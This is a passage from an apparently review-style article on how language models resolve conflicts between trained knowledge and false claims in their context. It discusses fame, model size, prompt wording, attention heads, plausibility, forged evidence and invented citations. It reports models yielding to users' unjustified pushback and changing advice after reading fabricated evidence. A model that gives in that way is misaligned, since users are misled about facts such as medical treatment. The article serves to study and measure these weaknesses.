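Models generally hold on to well-known facts more firmly than obscure ones. Jeripity Venkata sorted the 450 questions by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets each month, as a rough measure of how often a model would have met it in training. On the least-viewed third of subjects, Llama abandoned its earlier answer for the false one 85% of the time, and on the most-viewed third 54%. Claude fell from 95% to 72%, GPT-5.5 from 95% to 71% and DeepSeek from 64% to 43%. Gemini barely changed, from 96% to 95%. Fame helped, but Claude and GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer on most of the famous subjects. (The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.5's rate on well-known facts as 94.6%, but this is its rate on the obscure ones.)

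To measure the effect without dividing subjects into thirds, Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression for each model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta\log(v+1)$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model follows the false sentence, *v* is the number of monthly page views, and α sets the starting level. The coefficient β, which shows how much fame matters, ranged from −0.38 for GPT-5.5 to −0.50 for Gemini, but the Gemini result was no longer statistically significant when the analysis treated hedged answers as a separate outcome.

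If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, each 2.7-fold increase in page views cuts the odds of following the false sentence by 31% to 40%. Llama's coefficient is −0.445, so if it follows the false sentence 85% of the time for a subject with 200 monthly views, it would be expected to do so about 67% of the time for a subject with 2,000 views and 42% for one with 20,000.

Page views may be a proxy for whether the model's first answer was right, which the regression doesn't account for. A model is more likely to be guessing about an obscure film, and giving up a guess is more reasonable than giving up knowledge. A famous subject may also make an impossible false answer easier to spot. When Jeripity Venkata removed the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone sentence, the link between fame and resistance weakened by more than half but remained statistically significant.

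Du and colleagues tested the same idea with better information about what a model had read. They used the Pythia models, whose training text is public. Their persuasion score ψ measures how far one piece of context *c* shifts a model's answers to a question *q*. To find how easily context in general shifts those answers, they average the score over many contexts, weighting each by its probability *p*(*c*). The result is the susceptibility score:

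$$\chi(q)=\sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q)$$

If three equally likely pages shift a model's answer about a small local museum by 0.75, 0.45 and 0.30 nats, the susceptibility score is the average, 0.50. If similar pages shift its answer about the Louvre by only 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03 nats, the score is 0.06. The susceptibility score, like the persuasion score, counts shifts in any direction.

Du and colleagues compared real people, places and other subjects with invented ones across 122 topics. Pythia-6.9B was significantly less susceptible to the text when asked about real subjects on 73 topics with open questions and on 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference. The researchers also counted how often a subject and its correct answer appeared near each other in the training text. Models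 were less susceptible when the pair appeared often, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Answers about frequent pairs were rarely easy to shift, while answers about rare pairs could be easy or hard to shift.

Augenstein describes experiments in which altered passages shifted models' answers more on facts that never change than on facts that change regularly, such as who is prime minister. By Bayes' rule, models should instead be readier to accept a new answer about something that changes. Whether a fact changes was also a stronger and more consistent predictor of these shifts than how popular its subject was.

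The measure may explain part of this result, since Augenstein's group based it on Du and colleagues' persuasion score. When there are two possible answers, a page that leaves a model 90% sure of a new answer scores 1.76 nats if the model was 10% sure of it before, but only 0.37 if it was 50% sure. If a model has seen several prime ministers in its training data and is already unsure which to name, a new page can shift its probabilities less. However, Jeripity Venkata reports that the variation in a model's answers barely correlated with the effect of context in those experiments, so the measure can't be the whole explanation.

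Jeripity Venkata found no effect of changeability, measured by the number of edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. But most of the questions were about settled matters, such as who directed a film, and the count included edits to any part of the entry.

### Size, training and the wording of the question

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested the widest range of influences. They repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick on 31 open-weight models. A typical prompt was "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They recorded whether the model continued with Warsaw or London. They built 47,299 such prompts using 218 countries, and smaller sets about sports, books, companies and languages.

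| What changed | Effect on the model's answers | How much it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Usually kept the trained answer more often | Weaker in some model families than in others |
| More common country name | Usually kept the trained answer more often | No effect in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B |
| Extra training after the model first learned from text | No consistent direction | Trained answers fell by 13 points in Qwen3 and rose by 21 in Ministral-3 Instruct |
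| Coherent false passage in place of one sentence | Followed the text more in all 31 models | From 1 to 57 points |
| Unrelated paragraph between the claim and the question | No consistent direction | False answers rose by 64 points in Pythia-2.8B and fell by 39 in Ministral-3 Base 3B |
| Different wording of the question | Could reverse the result | Up to 95 points |

Size matters partly because small models have less knowledge that could override a false claim. Without any false sentence, the smallest Pythia model in the test answered 13% of the questions correctly and the largest answered 53%. But size also seems to help when models can answer the same questions. On the 78 questions that all three Qwen models in Dutta and colleagues' test could answer, the rate of giving in to the user was 45 percentage points lower for the model with 9 billion parameters than for the one with 2 billion.

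How often a country's name appears in general text showed no effect in the larger Qwen3 models. Qwen3 learned from 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 300 billion for Pythia, and may have seen even the least-mentioned countries often enough to know their capitals firmly. Fouilhé and colleagues also suggest that the frequencies they measured may not match those in Qwen3's training data. The first explanation would fit Jeripity Venkata's results, since even a little-known country appears in far more text than a forgotten film.

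The wording after the false claim had the largest effect. When the sentence naming a false capital was followed by "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", or the equivalent for another country, Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital. When it was followed by "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model gave the true capital 95% of the time. The model had the knowledge in both cases, but the question format may make the false sentence look like material for a comprehension exercise, while "of course" suggests that common knowledge will follow.

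These exact figures probably don't apply to chat assistants. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model raw text to continue, without the usual markers for a user's message and an assistant's reply, and limited answers to ten tokens. This kept the comparison fair, but models designed to reason before answering had no room to do so. Still, changing the wording shifted the result by 95 points, so no single prompt can show how strongly a model relies on its own knowledge over the text.

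### Memory heads and context heads

Some researchers have looked inside models for the parts that resolve these conflicts. Most current language models process text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which are small components that carry information from one word to another. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied the heads in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They chose countries whose capitals the model could already name and put a false sentence, such as "The capital of France is Rome," before the question.

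They then switched off different parts of the model to see which ones changed its answer. In GPT-2 XL, the early layers added information to individual words. The later layers moved information about the question to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and then added the possible answers there. "Rome" came from the false sentence. "Paris" came largely from the model's associations with the word "France", including its appearance in the false sentence, so the false sentence also supported the correct answer.

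Jin and colleagues identified memory heads, attention heads that mainly carried the remembered answer, and context heads, which mainly carried the answer in the text. To test whether these heads controlled the answer, the researchers switched off a small share of them in eight models, including GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Without the heads that worked against memory, the models gave the remembered capital city 93.7% of the time on average, up from 49.7%. Without the heads that worked against the text, they gave the capital in the text 88.8% of the time, up from 50.3%.

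This is good evidence that those heads affected the answer, but it doesn't show that each has only one function. Jin and colleagues warn that the same heads may serve other functions and that removing them could damage other abilities. The effect on new subjects also differed between models. Switching off heads chosen using the questions about capitals raised Llama 2 7B's use of memory on questions about continents from 31% to 91%, but GPT-2 XL's only from 42% to 53%.

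Fouilhé and colleagues found further evidence that models resolve the conflict in their later layers. They estimated which answer each model favoured after every layer, and in every family the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. They also report a 2025 finding by Gaotang Li, Yuzhong Chen and Hanghang Tong that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A head that promotes the true answer on one prompt may promote the false one on another, so switching off a fixed set of heads may not reliably protect a model from false claims.

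## Does a plausible falsehood persuade more than an absurd one?

How plausible a false claim is is separate from how well the model has learned the truth. A model that hasn't learned a museum's closing time can still rate 6 pm as a plausible answer and 3 am as an implausible one.

By Bayes' rule, a model should treat those two claims differently. The listings page that raises the chance of a 6 pm closing from 5% to about 49% would raise the chance of a 3 am closing from, say, one in 100,000 to about one in 5,600. A model that accepts plausible falsehoods more often than absurd ones is therefore reasoning correctly up to a point, but users are least likely to catch the plausible ones.

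### Errors of different sizes

In *How faithful are RAG models?*, later renamed ClashEval, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered the answers in real documents by measured amounts. They collected drug information, Olympic records, news stories and Wikipedia articles, and had GPT-4 write 1,294 questions that the documents answered. They first asked a model each question without a document, to find its own answer and the probability it gave that answer, then asked again with an altered document.

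For doses, records and news figures, the researchers multiplied the correct value by ten factors between 0.1 and 10. A 30 mg dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, could become 3, 12, 45 or 300 mg in the altered document. They shifted years by up to a century in 20-year steps. Names and cities can't be scaled this way, so a model wrote slight, significant and comical changes. For example, Bob Green became Rob Greene (slight), Bilgorn Grevalle (significant) or Blob Lawnface (comical).

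In all six subjects, GPT-4 followed the altered document less often when the document's value was further from the model's own answer and when the model was more confident in that answer. On average, acceptance fell by 2.3 percentage points for each 10-point rise in confidence (a slope of −0.23). The slope ranged from −0.10 for news to −0.45 for years, with drug doses at −0.26. These effects are modest, since at the average slope, even going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower acceptance by only 23 points. The effect of distance appeared among both the more and the less confident answers, so confidence alone doesn't explain it.

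A later version of the study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus. The models followed the document between 31% and 63% of the time when their own answer was right and the document was wrong. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus followed the document 30% less often than GPT-4o. The overall rates depend on which errors the researchers chose, and a test with more tenfold errors would have made every model look more resistant.

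When a model's own answer was wrong and the document was right, the model kept its wrong answer only 4% to 7% of the time. Wu and colleagues also tried a simple correction. They ranked the probability of the model's own answer among answers given without documents, and the probability of its answer after reading the document among answers given with documents, then used the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The model gave up a right answer for a false one in 11% of all cases, down from 30%, but kept a wrong answer when the document was right in 8.5%, up from 2%.

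Distance from the true value is only a rough measure of plausibility. Cutting a 100-metre time of 9.63 seconds by a fifth gives 7.7 seconds, which no human could run, but the same cut turns a cost of $30 million into $24 million, which a news story could easily report. A tenfold error in a dose also looks like a misplaced decimal point, so a careful reader might reject 300 mg as a misprint for 30 mg. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on their own sense of which values were reasonable.

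### Plausible and implausible passages

In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues compared plausible and implausible passages. They counted a claim as plausible if it fitted common knowledge and basic logic. Suppose a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to boulders. The claim that the planet's gravity caused them is plausible, but the claim that a dance party did is not.

The plausible contradictions were passages from real documents. GPT-4o produced the implausible ones by rewriting a passage to make it "as implausible as possible" without turning it into science fiction. In one example, the United States Navy adopts the Whitehead torpedo in 1752, before the United States existed. The real sources give 1892 or 1894. A model then rated how likely each rewritten passage was to be true, from 1 to 5, with the two original passages as examples of a 5.

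The table shows how often each model gave its own earlier answer when told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge.

| Model | Passage agreed with the model | Implausible contradiction | Plausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 71.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 62.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 51.4% | 18.4% |
| OLMo2-13B | 57.5% | 50.4% | 31.6% |
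| OLMo2-7B | 55.7% | 31.2% | 11.9% |

Every model did worse with the plausible contradiction. The questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B scored below that, so the plausible passages were drawing them towards a particular wrong answer.

A supplementary table seems to contradict this result, but it appears to contain an arithmetic error. The table covers only questions that a model always got right when the passage agreed with it, and there Mistral-7B scores 63.5% with plausible contradictions and 45.3% with implausible ones. OLMo2-7B's scores in the four conditions are 100, 50, 33.3 and 25, which are exactly the running averages of 100, 0, 0 and 0. Undoing the running average for Mistral-7B gives about 27% with plausible contradictions and 50% with implausible ones, in line with the main results.

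A more serious weakness of the comparison is that GPT-4o was also instructed to remove any explanation from the passage, so the implausible passages were often less well argued as well as less believable. Some of the plausible answers may also have been true. A cleaner test would change only the claim, keeping the wording and amount of explanation the same.

Plausibility had less consistent effects on other tasks. When Sun and colleagues told models to answer from the passage alone, Qwen2.5-14B gave the passage's answer 70% of the time if it was plausible and 42% if it was implausible. Mistral-7B gave the passage's answer less often if it was plausible (29%) than if it was implausible (38%). When models had to report the answers from two conflicting passages, all six scored between 2 and 13 points higher if one passage was implausible. An absurd answer may be easier to detect and list separately,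 even if it doesn't persuade the model.

### Professional errors

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026) compares false passages from several benchmarks on the same five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The most blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that wood is magnetic, came from *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025). Others came from ConflictQA, which Xie and colleagues built with new passages generated by ChatGPT. The study's researchers wrote a third group using exam questions in psychology, economics and health.

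For this third group, a model picked the most plausible wrong answer, and another model wrote a document defending it. One question describes a young man with a stab wound to the chest, low blood pressure, swollen neck veins and no audible heart sounds. The right treatment is to drain the blood pressing on his heart. The false document recommends draining the space around his lungs instead, explains away his normal breath sounds and cites a trauma manual. Someone without medical training would have little reason to doubt it.

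The researchers kept a question only if all five models answered it correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. They then showed each model the false passage and the answer options. The models mostly kept their own answers when shown FaithEval's passages. They followed the passage more often than not on every other set, and most often on the exam questions, especially in psychology. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted more than the other three.

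This ranking fits the idea that plausible falsehoods are more persuasive, but the sets differ in other ways. FaithEval's false claims contradict school science, which models probably know more firmly than professional psychology. The 80% filter doesn't remove that difference, because a model can answer two questions correctly every time and still be much easier to persuade on one of them. The sets also differed in passage style and number of answer options, and the researchers drew only 25 questions from FaithEval and 25 from each professional subject before filtering. The result is good evidence that a model's measured gullibility depends on the benchmark, but weaker evidence that plausibility alone explains why.

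The disagreement matters because a model can reject an absurd claim without knowing the right answer. Common sense is enough to reject a 3 am closing time for a museum, but the model has to know the museum's actual closing time to reject 6 pm. A high score on absurd claims may therefore measure a different ability from the one needed to catch an outdated page or a slightly wrong dose.

A model's overall score can also depend on the mix of plausible and implausible claims in the test. Based on its results in *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 would score about 68% if nine in ten contradictions were implausible, but about 38% if nine in ten were plausible. Errors in real documents are more likely to resemble the second mix, since people usually correct or ignore pages that give impossible answers.

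### When models accept absurd claims

Models don't always resist absurd claims. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took 203 clinical questions with reports of the trials that answered them, and replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball or a SIM card, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. Each question asked whether, given these studies, an outcome was higher with the treatment, lower, or the same as with the comparison. Models could also answer "uncertain".

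Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly reported whatever the altered trials showed. They responded in much the same way whether the real treatment had been replaced with bowling balls, mustard gas or a made-up word. Without the trial reports, they answered "uncertain" more often, so they could recognise the problem to some extent. A prompt encouraging scepticism helped a little, but even then each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was at most 13 percentage points higher for the replacements than for the real treatments.

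Some models made sense of the absurdity. One suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Another began calculating the percentage of patients in the "ladder" group without comment. Mo and colleagues also examined how Qwen2.5-7B represented the word "toaster" internally. After about six mentions in an altered trial report, a classifier trained to separate everyday objects from treatments identified it as a treatment. Scattering "toaster" through unrelated trial sentences didn't have this effect. The test covered one word in one small model, but it suggests that a consistent document can change how a model interprets a familiar word.

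The wording of the question partly explains these results. "Given these studies" can be read as a request to report what the studies found, and a model that reports their findings has followed the instruction. It should still mention that mustard gas is a poison, which the models seldom did.

Mo and colleagues' results also differ from those on FaithEval, where models usually resisted the false claims. One possible reason is that a model has already learned that wood isn't magnetic, and that answer is among the options. It has learned no answer to whether a bowling ball lowered blood pressure more than a placebo did. Absurdity may help a model reject a claim mainly when the model has learned a better answer. No one seems to have tested this directly, but a researcher could give models equally absurd claims about subjects they can already answer questions about and subjects they can't.

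### Who decides what is plausible?

In most of this research, language models judge which claims are plausible. Sun and colleagues had people check 30 questions for each of several tested models, but these people checked whether the passage supported its answer and whether the answer key was right, and didn't rate plausibility. If GPT-4o misjudges what is believable, the implausible passages will reflect its errors.

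*Choosing a Side is not Enough* has a more circular design, because the five models it tested also rated how plausible the false documents were, from 0 for scientifically impossible to 3 for "already true". When the models rated a document as more plausible, they pointed out the false claim less often and carried out tasks that used the document more often, from roughly 80% of the time to nearly 100%. Almost all of that increase came from Claude Sonnet 5, since the other models did nearly every task anyway.

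A model that fails to spot an error will probably give the document a high plausibility rating and use it without objection. The correlation could therefore exist only because models that miss an error once tend to miss it again. Averaging the five ratings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because models often have the same gaps in their knowledge. In some cases, though, a model rated a document as fully plausible and then objected to it when asked to use it. The researchers recommend checking the ratings against those of subject experts, which they had not done.

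The choice of judge can also change the size of a result. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned true, false and fictional data about Czech and Slovak subjects into text, and other models scored the results from 1 to 5. The researchers chose Kimi K3 as their main judge because its scores agreed best with human ratings. It scored the texts from false data only 0.05 points lower than those from true data. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the gap was three to four times as large. The judges scored finished texts, not the plausibility of claims, but a judge's knowledge could distort plausibility ratings in the same way.

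## Do detail and supporting evidence make a falsehood more convincing?

False claims often come with supporting material. The page that gives the museum's closing time as 6 pm might add that the new hours began on 1 March (specificity), that the museum can stay open later because the council paid for two more guards (explanation), and that the city's website has announced the change (apparent evidence from another source). A careful reader would treat these additions differently. Anyone can invent a date, and a good explanation can make a false claim seem likely, but an announcement on the city's website would be a second source if it existed. Researchers often add all three at once, so their experiments may show that a fuller story persuades models without showing which part persuaded them.

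### Web pages on contested questions

In 2024, Wan, Wallace and Klein tested some of these features on real web pages. They had GPT-4 write questions with disputed answers, searched Google for pages on each side, and took the most relevant passage from each page. After filtering, the set for one of their models had 238 questions and 2,208 passages, with an average length of 365 words. They scored each passage by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which the model sided with it. For a passage *p* that supports the answer *s* to a question *q*, this is

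$$\mathrm{WR}(p)=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\mathbf{1}[f(p,o,q)=s]$$

Here *O* is the set of opposing passages and *f* is the model's answer after reading both texts. The term in the sum is 1 if the answer agrees with *p* and 0 if it doesn't. If a passage is paired with six opposing passages in both orders and the model's answer agrees with it in 8 of the 12 comparisons, its win rate is 67%.

The researchers first looked for features that winning passages shared. Ease of reading and range of vocabulary made no difference. In four of the five models, all except GPT-4, passages closer in content to the question won more often.

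They then edited the passages and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" Adding information, adding scientific references or switching to a neutral tone generally made no difference or lowered the win rate. The win rate rose substantially when they added an opening line saying that the text was about the question, or a single sentence that made the passage's answer obvious. Relevance to the question mattered far more than the features people use to judge credibility.

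The instructions may explain much of this. The models had to use only the supplied text, as in a comprehension exercise, where a plainly stated answer is easier to use than one surrounded by references. Some of the edits, which came from an early Claude model, may also have made the passages worse.

The models' own ratings of passages didn't predict which ones persuaded them, so asking a model whether references make a passage more convincing would be a poor way to find out.

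No one seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. The closest later test is in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), where researchers added real references to the end of answers and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers. The references didn't raise the grades, and the model often called them "unnecessary" and marked the answer down. But the model was grading the quality of answers rather than judging whether a claim was true, and a reference can be evidence for a claim even if it doesn't improve the answer.

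### Fabricated evidence

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues found that supporting evidence had a large effect on belief. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on real news stories about eight subjects, including health, sport and politics. A third were obvious falsehoods, a third mixed true and false details, and a third were subtle distortions. GPT-4.1 also fabricated three pieces of evidence for each claim, then polished them to look credible. The table shows average belief in the subtlest claims, on the study's scale from 1 to 5.

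| Model | Claim alone | With draft evidence | With polished evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

The researchers count these as seven models, although the last two rows are the same model in two modes.

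The draft evidence barely moved the scores and sometimes lowered them. Most drafts read like social media comments. For the false claim that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones, the draft evidence was a comment from someone surprised to hear this. Such a comment shows only that the claim has spread, so the models were right to ignore it. The polished version described a report on Chile's national television channel in which local astronomers explained the danger. A real report of that kind would be much better evidence, so the higher scores moved in the right direction, given the information the models had.

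Belief rose by an average of 93% across all the models and all three kinds of claim, but percentages are easy to misread here because the scale starts at 1. GPT-5's belief in the obvious falsehoods rose by 140%, from 1.19 to 2.86, which is still on the side of disbelief. Its belief in the subtlest claims rose by 102% and ended close to 4. If the scale ran from 0 to 4, that 102% rise would be 210%. The average rise in points was about 1.5 for the obvious falsehoods and 1.6 for the other two kinds of claim.

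The wording of the question probably made the rise larger. The researchers asked whether the model believed the claim "based on the provided evidence", even when they had provided none. A model could reasonably give a low score because it had no evidence, then a high one because the evidence it received supported the claim. Asking how likely the claim is to be true, without mentioning evidence, would avoid this problem.

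Two experts in detecting misinformation also found the evidence credible. They rated 200 pieces of evidence from 1 to 5, without using a search engine, and the average was 3.79. The researchers counted any score of 3 or more as credible, which covered 89.5% of the pieces, though 3 meant "somewhat trustworthy but not fully convincing". A high belief score may therefore reflect good forgeries rather than a weakness that models have and people lack. However, the experts rated the evidence and not the claims, so the study can't show whether people's beliefs would have moved as far as the models' did.

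The experiment also used only false claims, so a model that gave real evidence its proper weight would look gullible if the forged evidence were good enough. Adding true claims with genuine evidence would show whether the models could tell them from false claims with forged evidence.

This matters for the study's best-known result, that reasoning made Qwen-turbo more vulnerable. When the evidence was polished, the model's belief scores were 23% higher with reasoning on than off. The researchers suggest that reasoning models look for a coherent conclusion in the text they receive and check it less against what they know. But reasoning might equally make a model respond more to good evidence, which would be an improvement. The result also comes from only one model, and *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models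 and larger models were harder to persuade.

The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is even weaker. Qwen2.5-72B ended with slightly higher scores than Qwen2.5-32B, but it had started higher. On the subtlest claims, its score rose less than the smaller model's, by 1.29 points compared with 1.79.

The subject of the claim also mattered. When the subtlest claims came with polished evidence, GPT-5 averaged 3.21 on health and 4.08 on sport. The researchers think safety training has made models more careful about health. Models may also have more general knowledge for checking a health claim than for checking a claim about one team's plans.

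A change in belief usually didn't change the model's advice. The researchers had GPT-5 write 800 requests for advice, such as "Do I need to get vaccinated?", based on claims it had rejected when they appeared alone but accepted when they came with evidence. Adding the evidence changed GPT-5's advice on 29% of the requests. Some of these changes were serious, replacing cautious advice with potentially harmful suggestions.

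GPT-4.1 wrote all the evidence, so part of the evidence's effect could come from a preference for model-written text. *The Silent Judge* (2025) mentions earlier work in which models acting as judges preferred their own writing when nothing identified the author. When the researchers added labels, the judges favoured text labelled as human over text labelled as a model's. These tests measured which answer a judge preferred, which isn't the same as how believable it found a claim. Comparing human-written and model-written forgeries with the same content would test the idea directly.

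### Names, figures and dates

Polishing made the evidence in *The Facade of Truth* more specific, but it also changed it in other ways. Over three rounds, the average length rose from 23 words to 51, the share of pieces with a date or time from 4% to 44%, and the share naming one of five well-known news organisations from 1% to 27%. Any of these changes could have made the evidence more persuasive, as could the switch from comments to reports.

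Other researchers assume that details make a falsehood more persuasive. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of misinformation written by models, generates its false passages with instructions to include names, dates and numbers "to increase believability". This is a reasonable way to make realistic test material, but it can't show that the details make the passages more believable unless there is a matching set without them.

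Kim and colleagues came closest to testing detail by itself, when they compared detailed passages with general ones. Detailed passages led models to state higher confidence than general ones did, and confidence estimated from repeated answers was also higher, but the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to its words did not show this increase. Every passage supported a true answer, so the test can't show whether detail makes a false answer more convincing.

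Telling a false claim as a story may also make it more effective. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models with 7 to 27 billion parameters to believe false facts that carried a special tag. The models acted on these facts more when the facts were written as a narrative. A narrative adds length and connections between events as well as detail, so detail may not fully explain the effect. Models trained to believe tagged facts may also respond differently from ordinary ones.

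The effect of specificity alone on whether models accept false claims is therefore poorly measured. A better experiment would start with a bare claim, such as the 6 pm closing time, and add an exact date to one copy and equally long but irrelevant text to another. Raters would have to check that the date didn't make the claim itself more plausible. The experiment would then repeat this with true claims. If the date raised acceptance of true and false claims equally, the added detail would not be helping the model tell them apart.

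### Reasons

There is better evidence that explanations persuade. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) put multiple-choice questions to eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, and collected cases where two models disagreed. They then challenged each model with the other's answer in three forms:

- the answer with all the reasoning behind it;
- the answer with about half of the reasoning cut out;
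- the answer alone.

Models accepted the rival answer more often when the challenge included detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong answer. The question and the rival answer stayed the same, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most. The faulty reasoning came from real attempts to answer the question and was not designed to deceive.

This response is partly sensible, because a chain of reasoning may point out a step that the model missed, and it gives a reader who can follow it more to go on than a letter alone. The models' mistake is failing to find the error in the reasoning. But they didn't always need a reason to give in, since they also yielded more readily to a user's casual remarks, with little or no justification, than to formal critiques. A tendency to agree with the user probably explains part of that result.

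The drop that Xie and colleagues found when they cut ChatGPT's opposing passage down to a bare answer supports the same conclusion. But the cut removed reasons, details and apparent sources together, so the drop shows only that the supporting material mattered as a whole.

Reasons can also change how plausible a claim seems. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by models shifted both people's and models' judgements of everyday common sense. The arguments could lead people to accept less plausible conclusions, even about matters they understand well without help. This makes it hard to separate the effects of plausibility and explanation in an experiment.

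### Invented citations

A citation is the shortest form of apparent evidence, since it points to support without describing it. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) attached real or invented citations to true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Their full benchmark has 220,564 prompts, but they tested four of the seven models on only about 15,000. They used another model to check each response for false content.

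The researchers report that citations increase errors overall, but this average combines true and false claims. On false claims alone, invented citations reduced errors by 7 to 14 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini. They increased errors by up to 5 points in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and made almost no difference to DeepSeek V3.2.

Invented citations increased errors on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 points. Llama made about 14 points fewer errors on false claims and 22 points more on true ones. In signal detection terms, it seems to have become more likely to reject any claim, without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. The Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both, so they got worse at telling them apart.

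The study's design may have made the models suspicious, because about half the citations came from a different field than the claim. A claim about chemistry might cite a law journal, for example, which a good reader should distrust. Real citations for general-knowledge claims had the same problem, because the researchers borrowed them from other subjects. The prestige of the journal made no consistent difference.

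The timing of invented evidence seems to matter too. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models and 500 medical questions. A simulated user made a false claim either in the first question or after the model had answered correctly. The user offered no evidence, cited one invented article, or appealed to expert agreement based on invented guidelines. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claim.

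| Evidence for the false claim | In the first question | After a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Invented guidelines and expert agreement | 3.08% | 5.67% |

Invented evidence made a false claim more persuasive when the claim came with the question, but less persuasive when it came as a later challenge. The researchers suggest that a model has to answer the question and assess the evidence together in the first case, but can concentrate on the evidence in the second. In the written reasoning of two of the models, sentences assessing the user's claim and evidence made up 18% of the text in the first case and 24% in the second. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

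The effect varied widely between models. When the claim came as a later challenge, citing one invented article cut Mistral-Small's rate from 14.8% to 4.6% but raised Qwen2.5-72B's from 7.9% to 12.6%. When the claim appeared in the first question, even the guidelines raised the overall rate by only about one percentage point. That increase is far smaller than the effect in *The Facade of Truth*, perhaps because a citation contains much less than a polished report, and perhaps because the models were answering medical questions instead of rating a claim "based on the provided evidence".

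### Weighing real evidence

Whether fabricated evidence misleads a model depends partly on how well the model handles real evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) tested this with published results in biology. A typical hypothesis was that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a particular kind of cancer cell. The models read up to 16 related results, one at a time, and estimated the probability of the hypothesis after each. The researchers withheld the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, so they could compare the models' estimates with it.

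If a model's probability moves from $p_{k-1}$ to $p_k$ after result *k*, the weight it gave that result is

$$w_k=\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}-\log\frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}}$$

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the move implies. The researchers then calculated a slope, β, which shows how much of the move the actual outcomes justified. A β of 1 means the moves were the right size, and a β below 1 means the model overreacted. For example, a model that gives a museum listing a likelihood ratio of 18 raises its estimate of the chance of a 6 pm closing from 5% to 49%. If its β were 0.5, the ratio should have been only about 4.2, which would have raised the estimate to 18%.

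On average, every model became more confident in a hypothesis after supporting results and less confident after opposing ones, but the models tended to overreact. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three-quarters of the time, yet their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. In the drug data, they gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way, and too much to broad summaries only indirectly linked to the hypothesis. The evidence was real, so the experiment doesn't measure gullibility, but a model that overreacts to real results has little protection against invented ones that look the same.

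Models can also give good evidence less weight when it is written in ordinary prose. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested models on sets of logical statements that couldn't all be true. One solution satisfied more of the statements, while another satisfied fewer but fitted what biologists would expect. When the researchers gave the statements directly, GPT-5.6 Sol found the better-supported solution 90% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 96% of the time. When they rewrote the same statements as reports from different laboratories, Claude often chose the expected solution instead, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed no statistically significant change. Some models may therefore accept a plausible falsehood even when the text they are given contains better evidence against it.

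## Does it matter who is said to have made the claim?

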